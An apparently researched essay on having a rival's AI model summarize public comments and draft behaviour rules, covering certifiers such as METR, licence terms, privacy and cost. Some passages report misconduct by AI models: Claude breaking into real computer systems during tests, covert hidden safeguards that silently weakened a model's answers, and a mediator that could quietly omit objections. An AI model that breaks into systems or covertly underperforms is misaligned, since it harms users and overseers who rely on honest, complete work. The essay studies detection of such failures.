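METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reports don't concern public input, but METR has to judge private material and tell the public what it found, as a certifier of the mediator would.

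*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of the August 2026 report. (Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version, which contained passages missing from the public one, but based their review on that document alone.

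They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. A right of veto weakens managerial independence even when nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. If a company does block a review, the public may never hear about it.

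METR had much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

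But the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A mediator's certificate should have a similar table.

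A public statement can be accurate and still leave out something important. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was plausible the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Similarly, a mediator could write that "fewer than half" of participants wanted a rule when 49% did. A certifier therefore has to check what a summary leaves out as well as whether each sentence is true.

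METR relies on Anthropic for access, but it has still published unfavourable findings. In May 2026, for example, it concluded that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's claim of very low risk (METR, 2026). But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

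The terms have since improved. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports that a METR team of six now has nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of its risk analyses. Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Before a public-input exercise, the developer could sign an agreement that lets the certifier publish its findings or, if the developer withdraws, announce the withdrawal.

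### What counted as "from scratch" in South Korea

A certificate of lineage also needs a definition that people can apply to awkward cases. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT faced this problem in a state-funded contest to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie other AI products. The contest aimed to make the country less dependent on foreign technology. Digital Today reports that the ministry's rule did not count fine-tuning a foreign model as developing a domestic one.

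Five teams entered the first evaluation, and three faced accusations of borrowing. The head of another AI start-up alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI). KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) at a public session on 2 January 2026. The accuser apologised, though the ministry still planned further verification. Critics also said that SK Telecom's model partly resembled a DeepSeek model. SK Telecom replied that the similarity was in the code for running the model and was unrelated to how it was trained.

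The third dispute concerned Naver Cloud, whose model used an already trained encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder converts images into numbers that a language model can process.

On 15 January, the ministry announced that it had eliminated two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the one it had planned. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that Naver Cloud had failed the independence requirement and cited the encoder's weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage went through. In practice, the ministry seems to have tolerated borrowed code but not borrowed trained weights, even in one component.

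Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that the first round gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for user feedback. Independence was apparently a separate pass-or-fail condition. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the second round, the ministry was considering different standards and points for building a model from scratch. The ministry was therefore still refining the criterion after using it to eliminate a team. When it offered the vacant place to new applicants, Naver Cloud and NC AI said they weren't considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026).

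The Korean rule would not suit a mediator. Naver's borrowed encoder wouldn't matter if the model were summarizing typed comments about Claude's rules, because the encoder came from Alibaba and handles images. But a rule about weights would allow a model distilled from Claude. A certifier should define lineage in relation to the governed model, cover each component the mediator uses, and publish the definition before choosing a model.

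Upstage's case also shows that a developer can answer an accusation much more convincingly if it has saved its model's checkpoints and logs.

### Five possible certifiers

| | Access | Competence | Funding | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Good where developers already submit models for testing | Strong on security, weaker on public input | Taxes | The government may want particular rules |
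| Private auditor | Set by contract | Strong on records, varies on AI | Usually the client | Wants the client's future business |
| Research nonprofit | By invitation | Strong on AI models | Mostly donations | Social ties to developers |
| Standards body | Usually none, because it writes criteria for others to apply | Depends on the committee | Members and sales of standards | AI companies may help to write the criteria |
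| Panel chosen by participants | Whatever the organiser allows | Knows what people meant, needs technical help | Usually the organiser | Members want their own views adopted |

None of these has a clear mandate to certify mediators. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but when the government gave the institute its current name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Checking how a company summarized people's opinions about an AI's political answers would be close to both subjects.

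In the United States, the greater worry is that the government has its own interest in the result. McMullan and Frazier describe a broad federal effort to influence AI models' values, including an executive order against "woke AI" and rules for government purchases. An agency under political pressure to promote certain values would be a poor judge of whether the public had asked for them.

Private auditors are used to checking that records are complete and unaltered, which is much of what a certificate would require, but they may have commercial ties to developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.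 A firm as large as Accenture may well meet that standard, but the partnership still gives it a reason to want Claude to do well.

METR is less exposed to that pressure because, by its own account, it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. It may also have the closest thing to a suitable mandate. In a September 2026 pledge quoted by Gyges, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A public promise by Anthropic to use an outside mediator could arguably count as one of those commitments. But METR's expertise is in dangerous capabilities, not public consultation. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, knows more about consultation, but it worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI and might end up certifying methods it helped develop.

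Standards bodies could write the definitions that the Korean ministry lacked. Auditors can already certify a company's system for managing AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. That certificate covers the company's procedures, so it wouldn't show whether a particular set of draft rules left out a common complaint. A new standard for mediation could cover this, though agreeing on one would probably take years.

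A panel of participants could judge whether the draft reflects what people meant. It shouldn't be the only check, because it would probably miss rare concerns. If 12 of 1,000 participants share a concern, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has only a 14% chance of including any of them. An elected panel might do worse, since people with unusual views would find it harder to win votes. The organiser could reserve some places for people whose comments were unlike the others.

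Splitting the work is probably the most sensible arrangement. A nonprofit or auditor would check the model and the records, funded by money the developer had committed in advance and could not withdraw. A panel would then read the drafts alongside a sample of comments and report whether the proposed rules reflected those comments.

### Would it be enough to publish everything?

If the developer published the prompts, drafts and edits along with the raw comments, certifying the model would matter much less. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, makes a similar case about AI safety in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. Otherwise, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

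This argument is persuasive for a small exercise. One person could read a thousand 100-word comments in about seven hours, so anyone who distrusted the mediator could check its work directly.

Privacy is the first obstacle, because people commenting on how a chatbot should handle suicide or illness may describe their own lives in enough detail for others to recognise them, even without a name. Removing those details could also remove the reason for the proposed rule. A certifier can read the originals and confirm that the published versions are fair, but must then keep the originals safe. METR (2026) reported two security incidents earlier that year, one involving a stolen access key and the other an unsuccessful attempt to reach internal data, but believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

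The number of comments is the other obstacle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a relevant set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

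Most public-input exercises will draw far fewer than a million comments. If one did draw that many, outsiders checking the mediator would also need a model to read the comments, and they would face the same questions about which model to trust. Reading a random sample would mostly reveal the common complaints.

The developer should therefore publish whatever it safely can and have the certifier check the rest. The certifier would report how many comments the developer withheld and whether any rule depended on them. If the certifier uses a model to read the withheld comments, it should publish that model's name and prompts too. Cotra acknowledges that METR explained its methods in a recent investigation but kept its prompts private.

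## Would licences and rivalry allow it?

A developer could probably rent a rival's model to summarize public comments without breaking the rival's terms. It's usually unclear whether those terms allow drafting rules with the model, and training on the drafted text would need the rival's permission. Most open-weight licences allow all three uses, so a developer that doesn't want to negotiate with a competitor can choose a model with one of those licences.

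### What the four contracts forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (the SpaceX company that now sells the Grok models) give customers ownership of what their models write, and Google claims no ownership. Customers still can't use the text however they like, because they also agree not to use the service or its output in certain ways.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, and from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so. A university that ran Claude on OpenAI's behalf would therefore face much the same restriction as OpenAI. Buying Claude through Amazon wouldn't avoid the restriction, because AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause.

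In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI forbids customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products. It makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. Anthropic could therefore use GPT to label a few thousand comments and train a small private classifier on the labels. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) include a similar ban but no such exception.

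SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, are stricter about training and looser about everything else. Customers may not train any AI system, competing or not, on the output unless their order form allows it, so even the small classifier would need permission. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* also barred customers from using a service to "help develop" anything similar to it or competitive with it. Drafting a competitor's rules would have been hard to defend under that wording, but the newer clause on output doesn't cover such drafting.

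### Summarizing, drafting and training

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing comments for people to read | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Drafting rules | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Apparently allowed |
| Training on the drafted text | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission | Needs permission |

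Summarizing is the easiest use to defend. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists analysing data and improving internal workflows among the things customers can do with Claude's output. A lawyer could object that the summary helps OpenAI decide how a competing model should behave, but that reading would also stop OpenAI's staff from using Claude to summarize customer complaints, and it's hard to believe Anthropic means to forbid that.

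Drafting a rule document may or may not count as building a product. The document is a specification, and writing the specification is normally part of building the product. That argument is strongest for Anthropic, which generates training examples from its constitution. But a draft is ordinary prose that staff will argue about and rewrite, and no model changes until somebody decides to use it. OpenAI could add that it writes the Model Spec mainly for people to read.

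OpenAI bans using its output to develop *models*, so Anthropic's lawyers could argue that GPT's draft only informed the people who wrote a document. Anthropic bans building a competing *product or service*. ChatGPT is a product, and the Model Spec describes how it should behave, so OpenAI would find it harder to defend using a draft by Claude.

Training is the clearest case, at least if the mediator's own sentences go into the training data, but it is less clear once people have edited them. If the mediator writes "avoid unnecessary moral commentary" and staff change it to "don't lecture people who haven't asked for moral advice", few people would still call the result the mediator's output, but none of the four contracts defines how much editing is enough to change that.

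Another awkward case is when another model turns the mediator's rule into training examples, so the governed model never trains on the rule itself. On its help page, Anthropic prohibits using outputs as "training targets", meaning text that a model learns to reproduce. The rule isn't a target here, but it still helped to train the model. The page isn't a reliable guide to such cases, because Anthropic also allows customers to train sentiment analysis tools on Claude's outputs, even though those tools would normally use the outputs as targets.

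A cautious developer could avoid most of these problems by having the outside model list objections and missing clauses while people write the rules. None of the outside model's text would then enter training. The broader bans on developing a competing model might still apply, but its developer would have to argue that using a list of public complaints violates them.

### The rival doesn't have to win the argument

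Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rule on competing products, and promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, as SpaceXSI can. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects customers better against termination, because OpenAI can end it only if the customer goes out of business or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days. OpenAI can still suspend the service for a violation.

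Outsiders might learn little from any dispute between the two companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require private arbitration. Anthropic's customers also agree that neither side counts as the author of the terms, which weakens the usual argument that a court should read unclear wording against whoever wrote it.

So a developer should get written permission before it starts, even for drafting. Anthropic's clause has an exception for uses "expressly approved by Anthropic", although it is not entirely clear whether the exception covers competing products or only reselling Claude. This hardly matters in practice, because the help page also refers to written permission and the two companies can always sign an amendment. OpenAI and SpaceXSI could put the permission in an order form, which in OpenAI's case overrides the main agreement where the two conflict.

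The permission would have to cover publication as well as use, because publishing the prompts, drafts and error rates is much of what would make an outside mediator trustworthy. Under OpenAI's agreement, neither side may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written consent, so a developer that announced "GPT drafted these rules" might be in breach. SpaceXSI treats information about how well its services perform as confidential, so a developer couldn't safely publish how many objections Grok had missed. Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use many preview models only for testing and may not show the output to third parties, though Google exempts some models, including Gemini 3 Flash on its cloud platform.

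Asking a rival for permission also gives it some influence over the exercise. It could attach conditions, and if it can end the contract, it could do so after seeing a draft it dislikes. The agreement should therefore settle the model, the dates and the right to publish before anyone collects comments, and the rival should give up its right to withdraw until the exercise ends.

### Cooperation and conflict in 2025

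The nearest precedent is an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early summer 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. Both published their findings on 27 August.

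The exchange shows that competitors can arrange special access when both want it. It also produced fairly candid results. Anthropic, for instance, reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall aligned as well as or better than its own models. This gives some reason to hope that a company could also tolerate unwelcome findings from a competitor in a public-input exercise.

But the two companies were examining each other's models, not using them to write anything. Neither had to put text from the other's model into a product. Each company also both gave and received access. The companies called the arrangement a pilot, and it isn't clear that they have repeated it.

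On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice, and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

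Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba considered the dispute unrelated to the joint tests. So Anthropic seems to have distinguished between measuring a model and using it to improve a competitor's product. Mediation falls between the two. It isn't a safety evaluation, and it is meant to improve the competitor's product, but it doesn't transfer any of Claude's coding ability.

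Reciprocal permission might be easier to negotiate than one-way permission. OpenAI could use Claude on comments about the Model Spec, and Anthropic could use GPT on comments about Claude's constitution, under matching terms. Each company would then have something to lose by withdrawing. The danger is that each would treat the other leniently, so the operators should be independent of both.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

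A rival could also keep supplying its model while making it worse at certain tasks. Anthropic briefly did this. It mentioned the practice in a long technical document but did not tell users when it happened.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. For requests about frontier model development, such as designing training pipelines or AI chips, Anthropic had added safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". They would reduce Fable's effectiveness in ways such as these:

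- changing the user's prompt before the model answered it
- adding a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning

Anthropic handled risky requests about cybersecurity and biology differently, by telling the user and passing the request to another model. It justified the new limits by saying that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that safeguards would keep it from helping the companies most willing to break those terms. It also said the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected.

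Researchers objected strongly to the invisible safeguards. The research firm SemiAnalysis and others called them "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised on 11 June, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). Dent (2026) reported the reversal the same day in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now has a changelog entry acknowledging that an earlier version described different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card with a longer extract from the changelog, states that the new safeguard passes flagged requests to an Opus model. The essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* identifies that model as Opus 4.8 and adds that users can now always see when this happens.

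A company can refuse to help a competitor, but it should tell the competitor that it is refusing. Not all critics objected to Anthropic's aim. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the secrecy a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want competitors building frontier models with Fable. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly accepts the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, and criticises the hidden limits most harshly.

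The hidden limits were aimed at engineering work, and there is no evidence that they ever affected a summary of public comments. But an automatic filter can misclassify requests, and a prompt such as "draft rules for training this AI model" looks more like model development than most prompts do.

For a mediator, a hidden limit would be worse than a refusal. A coder knows something is wrong when a program fails, but a weakened mediator would still return a fluent list of rules with, say, a quarter of the objections missing. The developer might conclude that the public had fewer complaints than it did, and nobody would have a reason to look for the missing ones. Checking that the service runs the genuine model wouldn't necessarily help, because a limit that applies only to certain requests wouldn't change the answers to ordinary test questions.

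The operator could test for this by adding, say, 50 invented comments, each making a different known objection. If the mediator normally misses 10% of such objections, it should miss about five, and chance would usually keep the number between one and nine. If it misses 15, something is probably wrong. To find out whether the AI topic is the cause, the operator could present the same complaints as if they were about a human advice line and see whether the mediator finds more of them. The operator would have to remove the invented comments before anyone used the results.

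Visible fallback is much easier to deal with because the operator can record which model answered each request and rerun any that went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, though mediation for a competitor may not resemble an average session.

Other companies can interfere too. SpaceXSI's contract, for example, lets it throttle the service or block particular inputs and outputs without prior notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken certain rules. A written permission should rule this out during the exercise, or at least require the rival to report every intervention.

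### Which open-weight licences would work?

A developer that downloads a model doesn't depend on a competitor's service, but it still has to follow the licence. Licences differ a lot, sometimes between versions of the same model.

| Model | Licence | Can another developer train on its text? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Yes, and DeepSeek explicitly allows distillation |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
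| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Yes, but very large products built on the model must display its name |
| Google's Gemma 3 | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes, but a model trained to imitate Gemma inherits its use restrictions |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Yes, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| xAI's Grok 2.5 | xAI community licence | No, if the new model is general-purpose |

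MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let people use, change and sell what they download, provided they keep certain notices. Neither restricts what users do with text the model produces, so they are the simplest choice for mediation.

Meta's naming rule applies to anyone who uses Llama's outputs to train or improve a model and then makes that model available. If Anthropic trained Claude on rules that Llama had drafted, Meta could argue that the next model's name should begin with "Llama". Anthropic would presumably reply that a few edited sentences don't count, but it would be easier to use another model to draft the rules. Meta also requires a separate licence from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. That would rule out Google, for instance, unless an outside operator could hold the licence in its own right.

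Older versions of a model may have stricter licences. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred people from using outputs to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1. An operator should therefore check the licence that came with the exact files it plans to use.

xAI's 2025 community licence is the least suitable. Users may not use the model or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any general-purpose AI model, apart from permitted changes to xAI's own. The word "improve" is broad enough to cover drafting, since the whole purpose of new rules is to improve the governed model. The licence is also revocable, so xAI could withdraw it after the exercise had begun. An Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its conditions.

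A licence that permits this use doesn't guarantee that the model's maker followed other developers' terms when building it. If the maker distilled the model from Claude against Anthropic's terms, using it to rewrite OpenAI's rules could draw the operator into a dispute between the maker and Anthropic.

### Draft rules and personal data

A developer may not want a competitor to see its unpublished rules, because they can reveal upcoming products. If a new section covers medical devices or romantic companions, a reader could guess what the company plans to sell.

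The standard contracts give some protection. Anthropic treats a customer's prompts and outputs as confidential and may not train on them. OpenAI promises not to use them to improve its services unless the customer agrees, and Google promises the same for paid use. But outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, Google can use what people submit to its free service to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. A university team that used the free service could give Google both the public comments and the draft rules.

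Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to designate some models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review whatever customers send to them, even if it has promised a customer that it will keep nothing. An Anthropic safety reviewer could therefore read an OpenAI draft sent to such a model. The reviewer would have a duty of confidentiality, but that might not reassure OpenAI.

Choosing the right role for the mediator removes much of the problem. A blind second drafter needs only the comments and the published rules, so it can work without the developer's unpublished draft. A critic needs that draft, so an open-weight model running on the operator's own computers would be safer for that role.

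Participants' privacy needs more care than the company's secrets. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health, sexual orientation and political opinions, and comments on a chatbot's rules may reveal any of these. The organiser needs a legal basis for processing such information, usually explicit consent, and has to tell participants who else will receive their data. Consent to share a story with OpenAI doesn't necessarily cover passing it to Google.

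The simplest approach would be to name the mediator's provider in the consent form and remove names and other identifying details from the comments before the organiser sends them out. Somebody should also check the redacted comments by hand.

SpaceXSI's contract also requires customers to send any personal data through a special service that deletes everything within an hour of answering. This is good for privacy, but it leaves an auditor with no SpaceXSI record to check the operator's copy against. The operator would itself need to save every prompt and answer and immediately file a copy with the certifier.

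### Could cooperation break competition law?

Companies often pay rivals for ordinary services, and this is rarely a problem. A developer that buys a summary from Google still makes its own decisions about its model.

The risk grows if the companies agree on what their models will do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty both restrict agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic swapped mediators and then both decided their models would refuse the same profitable kind of request. They might have reached the same rule separately because the public asked both of them for it, but shared meetings and drafts would make that harder to prove. Swapping confidential plans can be a problem even without an agreement.

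To reduce the risk of secret coordination, each developer should decide on its own rules, staff working on mediation should stay out of pricing and product launches, and an independent operator should pass on only what the mediation requires. Publishing the comments and drafts also helps, because information that everyone can read is less useful for colluding. A developer using a rival's open-weight model may not need to talk to the rival at all.

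### When the model disappears

A closed model can change or vanish between the first exercise and an attempt to repeat it. OpenAI's agreement lets it update its services periodically. If an update seriously reduces what a service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who may then cancel, though cancelling doesn't bring back the old model. For a single exercise, the operator can limit the effect of such changes by running every step within a few days and saving all the outputs.

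A developer can lose access to another company's model without warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service immediately when the law requires, and it accepts no liability for customers' losses. A developer halfway through a public input exercise using one of those models would have had to wait 19 days or finish with a different mediator.

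Changing mediators halfway is a bad idea because the two halves of the comments would then have been processed by models that behave differently. The operator should choose a backup in advance and test it on the same sample. If the first model becomes unavailable, the operator should rerun everything with the backup, which would be annoying but cheap.

Some developers can't access certain rivals' models. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their services only in supported countries, which don't include mainland China, so Alibaba or DeepSeek would need an open-weight model or another Chinese company's service.

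### The computing is the cheap part

The estimate below assumes that 10,000 people each write a comment of about 100 words, or 130 tokens. It uses the model's June 2026 launch price, which The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It also assumes that the mediator labels each comment separately, with 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens of output, most of it reasoning. The mediator then summarizes the comments in ten batches and writes ten drafts, reading the batch summaries and a rule document as long as Claude's constitution for each draft.

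| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label each comment | 6.3 million | 10 million | $563 |
| Summarize ten batches | 1.3 million | 0.2 million | $23 |
| Write ten drafts | 0.84 million | 0.2 million | $18 |
| Total | 8.44 million | 10.4 million | $604 |

Labelling accounts for nearly all the cost. A developer could skip it and spend about $40, but the labels let it count how many people raised each objection and check the mediator's count.

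Lawyers and engineers would cost far more than computing. Forty hours of outside lawyers at $800 an hour would cost $32,000, and four weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would add $16,000. The total, $48,000, is about 80 times the computing bill. If the job used ten times as many tokens as expected, the computing would still cost only about $6,000. The lawyer and engineer figures are guesses, and a company with a cooperative rival and good in-house lawyers might spend much less.

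Reading 10,000 comments would take one person about 70 hours, and paying each participant $10 would cost $100,000. Running a second mediator on the same comments costs almost nothing by comparison. The developer's choice of model affects the legal work most. If the model has an MIT or Apache licence, a lawyer could probably check the licence in a few hours, and the rest of the legal budget could go towards the consent forms and protecting participants' data.
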